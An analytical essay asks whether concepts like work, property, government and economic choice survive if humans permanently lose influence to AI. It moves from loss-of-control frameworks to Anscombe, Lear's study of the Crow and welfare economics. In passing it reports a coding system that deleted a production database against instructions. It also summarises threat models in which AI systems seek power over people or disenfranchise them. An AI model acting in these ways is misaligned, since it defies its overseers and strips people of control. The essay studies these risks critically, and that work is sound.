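# Whether work, property, status and government keep their meaning if humans no longer determine outcomes

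## What would it mean for humans to stop determining outcomes?

Economics and political theory describe people who produce, trade, save, vote, give orders and sometimes refuse to follow them. In both fields, people's actions affect what happens, and the basic concepts reflect this. Wages pay for someone's effort, ownership gives someone a say over a thing, and governments claim obedience from people who might refuse it. There was little reason to ask what would become of work, property, status and government if people stayed alive but their actions no longer affected what happened, because nothing else could run the farms, firms and ministries.

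Humanity could permanently lose its influence over the course of events without extinction or collapse, perhaps while living in comfort. Advanced AI might be able to bring this about, though nothing of the kind has happened. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the AI company Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. Their best guess was that the company was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of safeguards or training. That reason weakens as models improve, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) already treats it as plausible that the July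 models had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

### Control as setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by people's ability to achieve their goals. People are in control when they can choose goals within their reach and reliably bring them about, provided that the result would not have happened anyway. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants. In most other writing about AI, "loss of control" means that a system escapes oversight and nobody can constrain it or shut it down.

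Each part of the definition rules something out. Nobody controls whether they win an honest lottery, because nobody can win one reliably. The sunrise is reliable, but nobody controls it, because it happens whatever people do. Similarly, if AI systems ran the world and fed, housed and healed a population no matter what its members did or wanted, those members would not control their food, housing or health. They might still be very well off. Much confusion about AI futures comes from treating evidence of welfare as evidence of control, or the reverse.

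Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and to reset them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. For example, a job applicant may give up after many rejections and retire early instead. There must also be a working control loop, an idea from engineering, in which the controller senses its surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again to find out what the intervention did. A thermostat attached to a heater is the standard example of such a loop, but it doesn't set its own goal, since someone else has to choose the temperature.

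A loop is of little use unless it has the capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby named this the law of requisite variety in 1956. A heater that keeps a house warm in a mild winter but not in a blizzard lacks this capacity, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Unused capacity doesn't count, so a boiler that someone has locked at half power should be treated as having half the capacity. Chin and colleagues apply the same idea to democracies, which need frequent enough elections, and a way to remove leaders between them, to correct their own mistakes.

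The remaining requirement is alignment of sub-goals, meaning that whoever carries out part of a large undertaking must aim at things that serve the whole.

If any of the four fails, humans lose some control, so they can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence are less able to reach sound verdicts, but the software that produced the evidence has not taken over the courts.

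We can say who is in control only if we specify what they control. A delivery company, for example, wants parcels to arrive on time at a tolerable cost. It sets routes and schedules, and uses rules and bonuses to make drivers likely to keep to them. The driver decides how to brake, where to park and which parcel to unload first. The company cannot control these details itself and doesn't need to. The driver, in turn, has no say in whether the company looks for new customers. The same hire can be routine for the company, though taking the job may be one of the larger decisions in the driver's life. If snow closes a road, the driver can no longer meet the day's goal, but the company can send the goods another way. The driver has then lost control of the route, while the company still controls delivery.

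A claim that "humans have lost control" needs to specify which humans and what they no longer control. People can give up many low-level decisions while keeping the high-level ones, or lose the high-level ones while still choosing what to eat and how to decorate their homes.

### Deciding, influencing and being needed

Discussions of automation tend to blur the differences between deciding an outcome, influencing it and being needed for it. At the delivery company, the board decides whether to open a new depot. Drivers who complain about the site, or whose union threatens trouble, influence the decision but cannot settle it. And as long as trucks cannot move without drivers, the company needs them, whatever they think of the depot.

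Being needed and having influence can each exist without the other. Oarsmen chained in a galley were needed to move the ship but had no say in where it went. If a delivery company buys driverless trucks, it stops needing its drivers, but they may still own shares in it or vote for the politicians who regulate it. Being needed gives people influence only when they can withhold what others need from them, and the oarsmen were chained to prevent this.

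In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales uses a similar point against a common picture of AI takeover, in which AI systems seek power over people in order to pursue their own goals. The systems might want this power to use people's labour and to stop people interfering. Very weak systems could not get it, and very strong ones would have little use for it, since they could do the work better themselves and would have little to fear. The argument therefore works best for systems in a middle range, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". Bales also raises the possibility that systems would subdue people while passing through this range and leave them alone afterwards, but notes that if people are of no value to AI systems, those systems have one less reason to avoid harming them.

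So it is logically possible for people to have influence even if nobody needs them, though in practice they may well have none. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that replacing human labour and thought would weaken the influence people have over economies and states through means such as voting and consumer choice. This is a causal claim, so it needs evidence about institutions, which definitions cannot supply.

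### Full, partial and temporary loss

Losses of control differ in extent and in whether humans can reverse them. Full loss of control means that living humans have no meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and no realistic way to regain it. A partial loss affects only some domains or some people, or reduces control without ending it, so humans keep some influence. In a temporary loss, humans may lose control completely but still have a realistic way to regain it. Law has long had rules for roughly similar cases, such as military occupation and guardianship.

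Full loss of control is a stricter condition than its name suggests, because it requires that no human can even nudge outcomes. People who can no longer decide outcomes but can still nudge them have lost control in the sense of Chin and colleagues, but not fully. If a dictator commands the machines that run the world, billions of people have lost control, but the loss is partial because a human still decides outcomes.

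The word "meaningful" matters here because living things always affect their surroundings. An elephant in a zoo that refuses its hay may get different hay, but it does not help to run the zoo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines meaningful agency as people's practical ability, working through suitable institutions, to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It does not require people to watch every action or understand every component.

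Their paper also distinguishes the permanent disempowerment of people who survive from human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on machines is not enough, nor is delegation that people could withdraw or an interruption that ends. Formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared, for example if a parliament went on sitting and voting.

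Some notation helps to keep the two halves of the test apart. Sienicki and Sienicki write *H*(*t*) for the influence people have at time *t*, on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). They write *Q* for the probability that people keep their influence or get it back, given that some hazardous process has occurred:

*Q* = 1 − *P*(permanent loss of agency | hazardous process)

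*H* can be close to 0 while *Q* is high, for example if AI systems have taken over every important decision this year but people have a tested procedure for taking the decisions back. *H* can also be fairly high while *Q* is low, as when ministers still settle many questions but hand over more of them every year and let the means of taking them back deteriorate. A *Q* close to zero is only an estimate of what is likely, so showing that a loss is permanent requires explaining why people could not reverse it.

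This makes full loss of control hard to establish, and people living through it could perhaps never be sure of it. A century without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible. Better evidence would come from what allows or prevents recovery, such as who can shut the machines down, who holds the weapons, and whether any humans still know how to run a power grid. Sienicki and Sienicki give no thresholds for *H* and no estimates of *Q*, and they leave open how influence is spread among people. Their test helps show which parts of a claim somebody has argued for and which they have skipped.

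Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has published a scale that looks as if it should fit these distinctions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They placed each one by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Three grades came out of this:

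- "Deviation" covers events that do some harm and are fairly easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, which Stix and colleagues took from a US government threshold for national-level events and adjusted for inflation.
- "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can still contain it, possibly at great cost.
- "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The case they give is the extinction of humanity.

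This scale has no place for a humanity that is prosperous but has no influence. Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment out of scope because of its uncertain nature, but their method could hardly have detected it anyway. They used economic impact as a proxy for severity, and an economy that AI systems run well might show no loss when people stopped mattering to it. Although severity and persistence are worth distinguishing, they used the same dollar estimate for both, so each scenario gets the same score on both axes and the graph cannot show a harm that is total but brief, or painless but permanent.

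Their comparison of official definitions is more helpful. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that many governments back, uses "loss of control" only for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A coding system that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions arguably meets the European definition, but it comes nowhere near the Safety Report's, because people could easily take back control. Two people who both call loss of control a serious risk may therefore have very different events in mind.

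Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over someone, that is, an illegitimate ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach who drills a team with its consent and for its good has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of all influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, so that neither democratic voters nor a human dictator could affect them.

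Full loss of control is complete and permanent disenfranchisement. It need not incapacitate people much, since they could still eat well, love their families and play music without affecting the world's direction. Whether it brings domination is a harder question, because that depends on whether the power over them is legitimate.

Bales is cautious about how easily any of this would happen. Unlike power over others, the power to do things does not require anyone to be subject to it. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients benefit too. More capable AI therefore does not automatically make humans weaker. Disenfranchisement would follow only under further assumptions, mainly that the systems have goals broad enough in time and scale to give them reason to steer civilisation. A system whose goal is to give good advice on one stock trade in the next minute has no use for the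 long-term future. Bales mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that many systems with narrow goals might together displace humans without any of them aiming to. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting it is speculative.

AI systems might leave decisions with people but shape what people want. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement, though it raises similar issues. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, it looks more like a loss of control, because setting one's own goals is half of control.

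### Did humans ever determine outcomes?

According to one old line of thought, humanity has no control over outcomes to lose. Adam Ferguson, a philosopher of the Scottish Enlightenment, wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Two centuries later the economist Friedrich Hayek used the phrase to describe markets, language, money and much of law. No one designed English grammar, and no one person sets the price of bread in an open market. Chin and colleagues record a version of this argument in the AI debate, that we cannot lose control because we never had it. They also discuss Watson and Brezovec, two social theorists who hold that outsiders can "perturb" a social system but never command it.

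The problem seems worse for individuals. In an election with two candidates and 1,000,001 voters, one vote decides the result only if the other million split exactly in half. If those million vote independently and each is equally likely to choose either candidate, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 1,250. If each instead has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the leading candidate, the chance of a tie falls to around 1 in 10<sup>90</sup>. For practical purposes, a single voter in a large and slightly lopsided election has no effect on who governs.

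But the objection is wrong, because the voters in that same election decide the result together even though each one's influence is negligible. With the vote at 51 to 49, the result flips if slightly more than one voter in a hundred changes sides. Markets work the same way. One shopper who gives up bread changes nothing, but if half the shoppers give it up, bakeries close. The institutions Ferguson had in mind are also, in his own phrase, the result of human action. Hayek's case for markets depends even more on people determining outcomes together, because he valued prices for gathering up what scattered people know and want.

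Economic and political theory therefore needs only that human actions, added together, shape results, even if nobody plans, foresees or likes those results. One can test this by imagining a large number of people acting differently and asking whether the outcome would change. In every market and every state so far, the answer has often been yes. After a full loss of control it would be no, because whatever was in control would correct for the change, as a thermostat with a strong boiler corrects for an open window. In Ashby's terms, people would have become one more disturbance that the system had the capacity to absorb.

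Chin and colleagues make a related reply to Watson and Brezovec, who recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions. A delivery company gets its parcels delivered in much the same way, without driving the trucks. If neither counts as control, we have no words to distinguish those who can steer a system towards their goals from those who cannot.

The objection does hold against the broader claim that humanity as a whole has controlled its history. Control requires setting goals, and humanity has rarely set any collectively. Hardly anyone wanted many of its wars, slumps and famines. Chin and colleagues accept that no one ever has absolute control, and that losses of control, as they define them, have been possible for a long time. If the question were whether AI could take away humanity's control over its course, a sceptic could fairly ask when humanity had it. But people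 in large numbers have always had some influence, which is why the definition of full loss is based on influence.

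## When does a concept stop applying, and when does it stop making sense?

A word can stay in use after the concept behind it has failed. If humans lost all influence over events, they might still use the words "work", "property", "status" and "government" every day, but that alone would be little evidence that the concepts had survived. A concept can fail by having no instances, by having no use, or by no longer making sense.

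Doctors still understand the concept "smallpox patient", but it has applied to no one since 1978. If someone caught the disease tomorrow, a doctor with a textbook could recognise it, and nothing else about medicine would need to change first.

A concept with no use still applies, but nobody has a reason to apply it. After a wartime shortage ends, an official could still work out each household's sugar ration, but the answer would make no difference to anyone because the shops are full.

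The third failure is more fundamental. Suppose people gave up football and forgot it. Someone standing in a field beyond a row of other people could not be offside, even by trying, because offside requires teams, a ball and shared rules. A historian could still explain what offside had been, but nothing people did would count as offside any more.

The threefold test is a working tool that borrows from several philosophers, none of whom presents it in this form. Elizabeth Anscombe and Alasdair MacIntyre wrote about words that stay in use after their original setting is gone, Jonathan Lear and Hubert Dreyfus about the end of a way of life, and Matthieu Queloz about the needs that concepts meet.

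### Words that outlive their setting

Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, argued that the concept of moral obligation had already lost its sense without most people noticing. She accepted ordinary uses of "ought", as in saying that a machine ought to have oil because it runs badly without it. But "ought" also has a special moral sense, which implies something like a verdict of guilty or not guilty on what a person does. Anscombe traced this sense to the centuries in which Christians thought of ethics as law given by God. When people gave up that view, they kept the word and the solemn feeling attached to it.

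Anscombe compared them to people who have abolished and forgotten criminal law and criminal courts but still have the notion "criminal". A philosopher who came across these people might conclude that a special sentiment gave the word its meaning. Anscombe thought that David Hume had found moral obligation in a similar state, and that the moral "ought" had become a word of "mere mesmeric force". She advised dropping it and doing ethics as Aristotle did, with more specific words such as "unjust".

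Immanuel Kant wrote of people legislating for themselves. Anscombe found this absurd because legislation "requires superior power in the legislator". She compared it to calling every decision a person makes a majority vote, carried by one to nil. If she was right, an assembly with no power over anyone could follow every procedure of a parliament and still not be making law.

Pigden's *Anscombe on 'Ought'* disputes Anscombe's history of the moral "ought". If the word had got its force from God's commands, believers should have treated "you ought to do this" and "God commands this" as the same thing, but many did not. Ralph Cudworth, Samuel Clarke and Richard Price, British clergymen and moralists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, held that people should obey God because it was already right to do so. On Anscombe's account this would have been a crude mistake about the meaning of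 a common word, yet educated Christians read these writers and took them seriously. Thomas Hobbes, whose view was closer to the one she attributed to Christians in general, had his books burned at Oxford.

Anscombe could reply that divine law originally gave "ought" its force and that the word later became independent. But Pigden points out that the word would then have been independent while Christianity still flourished, so it could still make sense after Christianity declined.

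A concept can arise in a certain setting without needing that setting, so its origin does not seem enough to show that it would stop making sense elsewhere. Wages, title deeds and parliaments all arose among people whose actions affected what happened. Whether they would stop making sense without such people depends on what the concepts require now.

MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), developed Anscombe's thought into a story about science. The public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Rioters burn laboratories and lynch physicists, and a "Know-Nothing" movement takes power, abolishes science teaching and imprisons or executes the remaining scientists. Later generations try to revive science from half-chapters of books, charred pages and instruments that nobody knows how to use. Adults argue about relativity and phlogiston (a substance that early chemists thought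 burning things released), and children memorise what is left of the periodic table and chant theorems of Euclid like spells. People use words such as "neutrino" and "specific gravity" in orderly and connected ways, and hardly anyone realises that they are not doing science.

MacIntyre believed that moral language is in this state. Whether or not it is, his story shows why fluent speech is poor evidence that a concept still works. Philosophers in the imaginary world would be no help, he thought, because they would carefully describe how people used the words and find nothing wrong. This is a difficulty for his own view, since it isn't obvious what would reveal the disorder. He mentions one symptom: people argue from rival premises and can say nothing further to support any of them. Another sign would be that nothing in people's practice could show them they had got a word wrong. The revivalists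 have no such check on their use of "specific gravity", whereas a real chemist who misjudges a liquid's specific gravity finds that something sinks when it should have floated.

### Plenty Coups and the coup-stick

MacIntyre's catastrophe is imaginary, but the Crow, a people of the northern Plains, went through a real one. Near the end of the nineteenth century, under pressure from the United States, they gave up their hunting life and moved onto a reservation in Montana. Plenty Coups, their last great chief, ended his life story there when he told it to the writer Frank Linderman in the late 1920s. He said that once the buffalo were gone, his people lost heart and could not recover it, and that "after this nothing happened."

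In the ordinary sense, a lot happened. According to *Time*'s review of Linderman's book, Plenty Coups urged young Crow men to enlist when the United States went to war with Germany, and the government chose him to lay a wreath on the grave of the Unknown Soldier. In *Radical Hope*, Lear (2006) asked what Plenty Coups's remark would mean if it were true, though it could also be read as an expression of grief. In a later interview with Notre Dame's Institute for Social Concerns, *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear said he did not claim to know what Plenty Coups really meant. *Radical Hope* is therefore better evidence for how a concept could collapse than for what the Crow of that time believed.

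Lear's argument starts from the coup, a feat of bravery against an enemy. In its central form, as the philosopher Charles Taylor explained in a 2007 review for *The New York Review of Books*, a Crow warrior in battle planted a stick in the ground to mark a line he would defend to the death. The Crow moved with the herds, so the boundaries of their hunting grounds moved too, and they needed rival tribes to recognise those boundaries. An enemy who faced the stick had to acknowledge the line or fight over it.

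A warrior who planted his stick and then failed to hold the line was defeated and perhaps killed, but he had still done what he set out to do when he planted it. On the reservation he could push the same stick into the same soil, but he could no longer even try and fail, because there was no intertribal war and no enemy to recognise a boundary. In those conditions, Lear writes, "nothing can count as counting coups". He called the bare physical movements "a somewhat pathetic expression of nostalgia".

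Lear compares this to a woman who orders a buffalo burger at her favourite restaurant, where the waiter tells her that there are no more buffalo. She cannot have her burger, but diners can still order other things. If the institution of restaurants had disappeared, she could say the same words to a stranger, but they would not be an order, because nothing would count as one any more. Under the threefold test, the concept of a buffalo burger has no instances in the first case, while the concept of ordering no longer makes sense in the second.

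The damage went well beyond the coup-stick. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow about a century before Taylor wrote, found that war involved everyone. Girls as well as boys got their names from a famous man's exploits, women drew honour from their husbands' deeds, and the Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge. When war ended, it became unclear what it meant to be a chief, to be brave, or to raise a son who would never need a warrior's skills. One Crow woman said she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

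Taylor thought that people in modern societies have trouble grasping such a loss because the parts of their lives are less closely connected. If concert music disappeared, a violinist would suffer badly but could still be a parent, earn money or belong to a church. People who lose one role can usually fall back on others. A full loss of control would test this, because it would affect work, property and government at once. But it would leave intact much that has never depended on steering civilisation, such as friendship and music.

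### Impossible or unintelligible?

Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, complained that Lear wavered between a way of life becoming impossible and its becoming unintelligible. Someone whose beloved has died finds their old life impossible, but it still makes sense to them, and they long for it. Someone who has fallen out of love may be unable to see what they ever saw in the other person, and would find a reunion embarrassing. Dreyfus called the first condition devastation and the second collapse.

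By this standard, both of Lear's restaurant cases involve only impossibility, since the customer can still feel nostalgic for buffalo burgers in one and for restaurants in the other. To find her old life unintelligible, she would have to become a crusading vegetarian who cannot conceive of anyone wanting a buffalo burger. Dreyfus also asked whether the old chief Plenty Coups, when he left his coup-stick at the grave of the Unknown Soldier, thought that a life of heroic fighting was no longer possible, or could no longer understand why men would fight over territory and scalp one another.

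Lear answered in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that practical intelligibility breaks down, and that people overlook this because they frame the problem in terms of theoretical reason. A Crow elder could explain exactly what planting a coup-stick had been, so the act was still intelligible in theory. But he could not decide to plant one in the morning, because nothing he did would count as planting one anymore.

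This seems a good answer, though Dreyfus had found a real difference. In the threefold test, a concept stops making sense in the way Lear described, when nothing people do can count as an instance of it. People may still understand the old practice and miss it. Dreyfus described a change in what people care about, which could come later or not at all. After a full loss of control, people who had voted all their lives might grieve for elections. Their great-grandchildren might learn about elections at school and not understand why anyone had cared about them.

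Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who commented on *Radical Hope* alongside Dreyfus, was more interested in how the loss looks from the inside. She read the book as a study of character in the manner of Greek ethics, about what a wise leader would do when a people's idea of living well has broken down. She also thought it raised a question in the style of Ludwig Wittgenstein about how a nation goes on when it has lost the concepts it lived by, and what it would mean to stop if the signs of going on have disappeared too. The Crow had rules for what counted as a coup, but none for telling whether a later practice continued the old one or only used its name.

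### What the Crow did next

As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream that seemed to foretell the end of the buffalo and to advise listening like the chickadee, a small bird that learns by watching others. He shared the dream with his people and, guided by it, led them into farming and a wary alliance with the United States. He urged young Crow to study so that white people could not use their knowledge to oppress them, and he led delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep large territories. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought such cooperation dishonourable. Lear declined to say who was right, though Taylor thought Lear's argument favoured Plenty Coups.

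Lear saw courage in this, but only in what he called a "thinner" sense. The old concept of courage came with detailed rules about coup sticks, lines and enemies. The thinner one required people to act well in the face of risk before they knew what a good life would look like, which Plenty Coups could do at a meeting in Washington.

The old concept had not entirely stopped applying either. Joe Medicine Crow served in Europe as an army scout in the Second World War. According to DW's *Joe Medicine Crow, war chief and scholar, dies aged 102* (2016), he led a charge behind enemy lines, stole horses from an enemy camp, disarmed an enemy and touched an enemy without killing him. These were the four deeds required of a Crow war chief. The horses, 50 of them according to American Indian magazine's *The Art of Capturing Horses*, belonged to retreating German officers. Hawkins's *Counting Coup on the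 Plains and Overseas* (2016) reports that when Medicine Crow came home, the elders asked about his war deeds and told him that he was a war chief.

Medicine Crow's deeds in Germany matched the old list of coups, but the need that had produced the list was long gone, because the war there would not decide where the Crow could hunt. His deeds therefore don't show that Lear was wrong, or that the coup had merely lacked instances until another war came along. In its notes on his memoir, the Montana Office of Public Instruction says both that the time for counting coup "in the traditional sense" is past and that he counted all four coups. So a concept can regain instances after its original purpose has lapsed, provided that someone still knows the rules and has the standing to apply them.

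That proviso distinguishes the Crow elders from the people in MacIntyre's story. The elders remembered what counted, so if Medicine Crow had come home with three deeds instead of four, they could have told him he was one short.

A more recent use stretches the word much further. Nina Sanders, a Crow curator, spent a year arguing over the design of an exhibition about her people at the Field Museum in Chicago. It was the museum's first exhibition with a Crow curator. At the celebration, a tribal leader told her that she had counted coups that day. Lear, who was present, said in the Notre Dame interview that Plenty Coups could never have imagined such a use, and that the concept had taken a hundred years to come back to life. There was a struggle with something to win, but nobody planted a stick or risked their life, so this could equally be called a new concept with an old name.

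The Crow example is only partly reassuring, because the Crow rebuilt their concepts while they still had some influence. They could lobby Congress, enlist in an army and negotiate with a museum, and other people had to respond. Their loss of control was severe but partial. People who had lost control completely could still redefine honour or courage among themselves, because they could live by the new definitions. They could also redefine "government" to mean a village dance committee, but that would not give them back a say in how they were ruled.

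### New technology and old needs

Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, use mechanical ventilators to show how technology can make it unclear whether a concept applies. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep some patients with severe brain injuries breathing indefinitely, although their brains showed no significant activity. Doctors and families did not know whether these patients were dead or alive, whether surgeons were permitted to take their organs, or whether switching off the machine would be killing. The concept of brain death and its accompanying ethical codes resolved most of this uncertainty.

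Hopster and Löhr describe a conceptual gap as a case in which something new arrives and no existing concept fits it. In a conceptual overlap, more than one concept seems to fit, as when people ask whether an AI system is an agent or an object. In a misalignment, a concept fits well enough, but using it expresses values that people would reject on reflection. Hopster and Löhr argue that in many such cases people adapt their concepts to keep them useful in changed circumstances, not to improve them.

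Marchiori and Scharp (2024), in *What is conceptual disruption?*, define disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of a concept or group of concepts. They deny that uncertainty is its defining feature. Astronomers were certain that the planet-like bodies around other stars were not planets, because planets by definition orbited the sun, so they coined "exoplanet". In 2011, physicists were very uncertain about neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, but a badly attached cable had produced the measurement and no concept had failed. People might likewise be certain how to use "property" or "government" in a world where neither concept served its old function.

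Most examples in this literature begin with a new thing that people have no good concept for. If humans fully lost control, they would often have the reverse problem, because they would still have the concept but no longer have what it described. In *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?*, Löhr argues that the disruptive changes are changes to the inferences that link concepts, whether or not any single concept changes. Today, we infer that someone who owns a factory has some say in what it makes. If AI systems ran every factory as they saw fit, that inference would fail even if the owner's name stayed on the deed.

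*Ideas as Remedies to Inconveniences* (Queloz, 2021) finds in Hume's account of property a method for working out what purpose a concept originally served. John Locke had looked for a natural relation between owners and their goods. Hume thought there was no such relation, and looked instead at why people would come to treat goods as belonging to someone. In his account, people are selfish and only somewhat generous, and goods are scarce and easily change hands. Unless something prevents it, this leads to fights. People therefore settle into a habit of leaving one another's things alone, as two rowers fall into a common stroke without promising to.

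Queloz calls this approach pragmatic genealogy. It starts from a need that people can be expected to have and shows how a concept or practice would meet it. Hume called the state of nature a "mere philosophical fiction", but the fiction is useful because it suggests which need a concept answers. One can then imagine that need gone and ask whether anyone would still have a reason to use the concept, as Hume did when he asked when justice would become useless.

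The method has a weakness similar to the one Pigden found in Anscombe. People may use a concept today for something its inventors never thought of. The coup-stick once marked the edge of a hunting ground, and Medicine Crow's coups helped make him a leader among people who no longer hunted for a living. Taking away the original need shows that a concept has become useless only if no other need has replaced it.

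### Three ways to depend on human agency

Whether a concept would survive a full loss of human control depends on why it relies on people's ability to act. Its definition or purpose may require that ability, or a theorist may have assumed it only for convenience.

Marchiori and Scharp supply something close to a test for whether a concept depends on agency by definition. They hold that concepts have constitutive principles, which users presuppose and expect others to presuppose. If someone sincerely denies that dogs are animals, we have some reason to think that they mean something else by "dog", though they may just have odd beliefs. Similarly, if someone said that a king abdicated by dying in his sleep, we would suspect that they did not know what "abdicate" means, because abdicating is by definition something a king does. We would not suspect this if they said that his reign ended in his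 sleep, because a reign can end without the king doing anything.

Marchiori and Scharp add that a constitutive principle can be false. The everyday concept of time includes the idea that two events either happen at the same moment or do not, whoever is watching. Physics has shown this to be wrong, yet the concept still works well enough for catching trains. So if "government" presupposes that subjects can disobey, that presupposition could be false, and people might still go on using the word without trouble.

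To establish dependence by purpose, one has to find a need that arises because people act, and show that the concept would have no use without that need. Speed limits, for example, are needed because some drivers choose to go too fast. On a road with only driverless cars, all running at speeds their software had already fixed, a car could still be over or under the limit, but the limit would no longer restrain drivers. It would be useless only if it served no other purpose, and engineers might still use it as a target when they wrote the software.

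A modelling assumption is different because it belongs to a theory about the thing, not to the thing itself. A mathematician may model a queue as shoppers at a till. To find out whether the shoppers matter, one can replace them with parcels on a conveyor belt and see which results still hold. The average wait may be the same. But if the model allows shoppers to leave when the queue is too long, parcels can't replace them, because that part of the model depends on somebody choosing.

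The way a concept depends on human agency roughly indicates what will fail when that agency disappears. If agency is part of the concept's definition, the concept no longer applies to anything, and if the surrounding practice disappears too, it stops making sense. If the concept loses its purpose, it is no longer useful. If agency was only a modelling assumption, the theory may need rewriting while the concept stays the same.

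The answer can also depend on whether the concept needs human agents or only agents of some kind, and on how much agency it needs. Chess needs players who choose moves, but computers can play each other. A promise to come to dinner needs someone who can turn up or stay at home, and people with no influence over the course of civilisation could still do either.

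## Does economics need humans to be the ones who choose?

In economic theory, people choose between work and leisure, tea and coffee, or spending and saving, and their choices together determine prices and output. If AI systems made every choice that mattered, much of the mathematics could stay the same. It is less clear what the results would mean for people, because economists use choices both to explain what happens in an economy and to judge whether the outcome is good for anyone.

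### What choice does in economic theory

In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means that have other uses. A farmer with only one field, for example, has to choose between planting wheat and grazing sheep there. "The economist is not concerned with ends as such," Robbins wrote, in a passage that DBx's *quotation of the day 4294* (2023) reproduces. The ends could be noble or base, as long as pursuing some meant giving up others.

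This definition would change little without the word "human". A program that divides limited electricity between two tasks also gives up some of one to get more of the other. The formal theory of choice requires only that the chooser can rank any two options and that its rankings are consistent, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

Economists generally judge whether an economy is good for people by how far it lets them satisfy their preferences, which economists take as given. If a shopper picks tea when coffee costs the same, economists infer that she prefers tea, and they usually assume that she is better off with it. Since the 1870s, most economists have also explained a good's value by how much people want a little more of it. This accounts for why diamonds cost more than water even though nobody can live without water. If a machine picked the tea, an economist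 could still predict the machine's next choice. But unless the machine chose as the shopper would have, its choice wouldn't show that she was better off.

Consumer sovereignty, the idea that consumers' wants direct what an economy produces, depends on people by definition. When people switch from coffee to tea, the price of tea rises, growing it becomes more profitable, and farmers plant more of it without anyone ordering them to. A small version of this could survive a full loss of human control. AI systems might give everyone an allowance to spend in shops, and the shops might stock more tea when people bought more of it. If the allowances came to one per cent of output, people would decide what that one per cent consisted of, but not how large the allowances were or what the other 99 per cent was for.

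People can also keep their money and let AI systems choose what to buy with it. Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider such "proxy consumers" in *An Economy of AI Agents*. Nobody can spell out all their preferences in advance, so a proxy will sometimes buy the wrong thing, as if the customer had made a mistake. If enough proxies do this, prices may stop reflecting what people want, and producers will respond to the mistaken purchases.

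Proxies' mistakes don't distort prices if each buyer is too small to affect them and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. A million proxies that err at random would leave the demand for tea roughly unchanged, but they would shift it if they all ran on the same model and shared a slight bias towards one marketplace. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model in which the distortions lower prices so much that consumers end up better off, even after accounting for the mistakes. Consumers can therefore benefit from handing over their shopping, but those who benefit in this way are not directing production.

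### The First Welfare Theorem

According to the First Welfare Theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient under certain conditions. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, firms maximise profit, and supply equals demand. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

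The main conditions are that everyone takes prices as given, that everything that affects people's welfare has a price, and that nobody affects anyone else except through prices. There must also always be some small change that would make a person better off, so that nobody has money they have no use for.

The proof uses *p* for the prices, *x*<sub>i</sub> for the bundle that person *i* buys in equilibrium, and *p*·*x*<sub>i</sub> for the cost of that bundle. If the theorem were false, the economy could produce different bundles, *y*<sub>i</sub>, that make some person *k* better off and nobody worse off.

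1. Person *k* could not have afforded the better bundle, or *k* would have bought it. So *p*·*y*<sub>k</sub> > *p*·*x*<sub>k</sub>.
2. Nobody else's new bundle can be cheaper than their old one. If it were, they could have bought something slightly better than the new bundle with the money left over, and they would have done so. So *p*·*y*<sub>i</sub> ≥ *p*·*x*<sub>i</sub> for everyone.
3. Adding these up, the new bundles together cost more than the old ones: Σ *p*·*y*<sub>i</sub> > Σ *p*·*x*<sub>i</sub>.
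4. But firms are already maximising profit, so no output the economy can produce is worth more at these prices: Σ *p*·*y*<sub>i</sub> ≤ Σ *p*·*x*<sub>i</sub>. This contradicts step 3, so the better bundles cannot exist.

The first two steps of the proof assume that the person who chooses is the person whose good counts, and the remaining steps are arithmetic and bookkeeping. We can conclude that *k* could not afford the better bundle only if *k* was the buyer, or if the buyer wanted exactly what was good for *k*. Otherwise, the better bundle may have been affordable.

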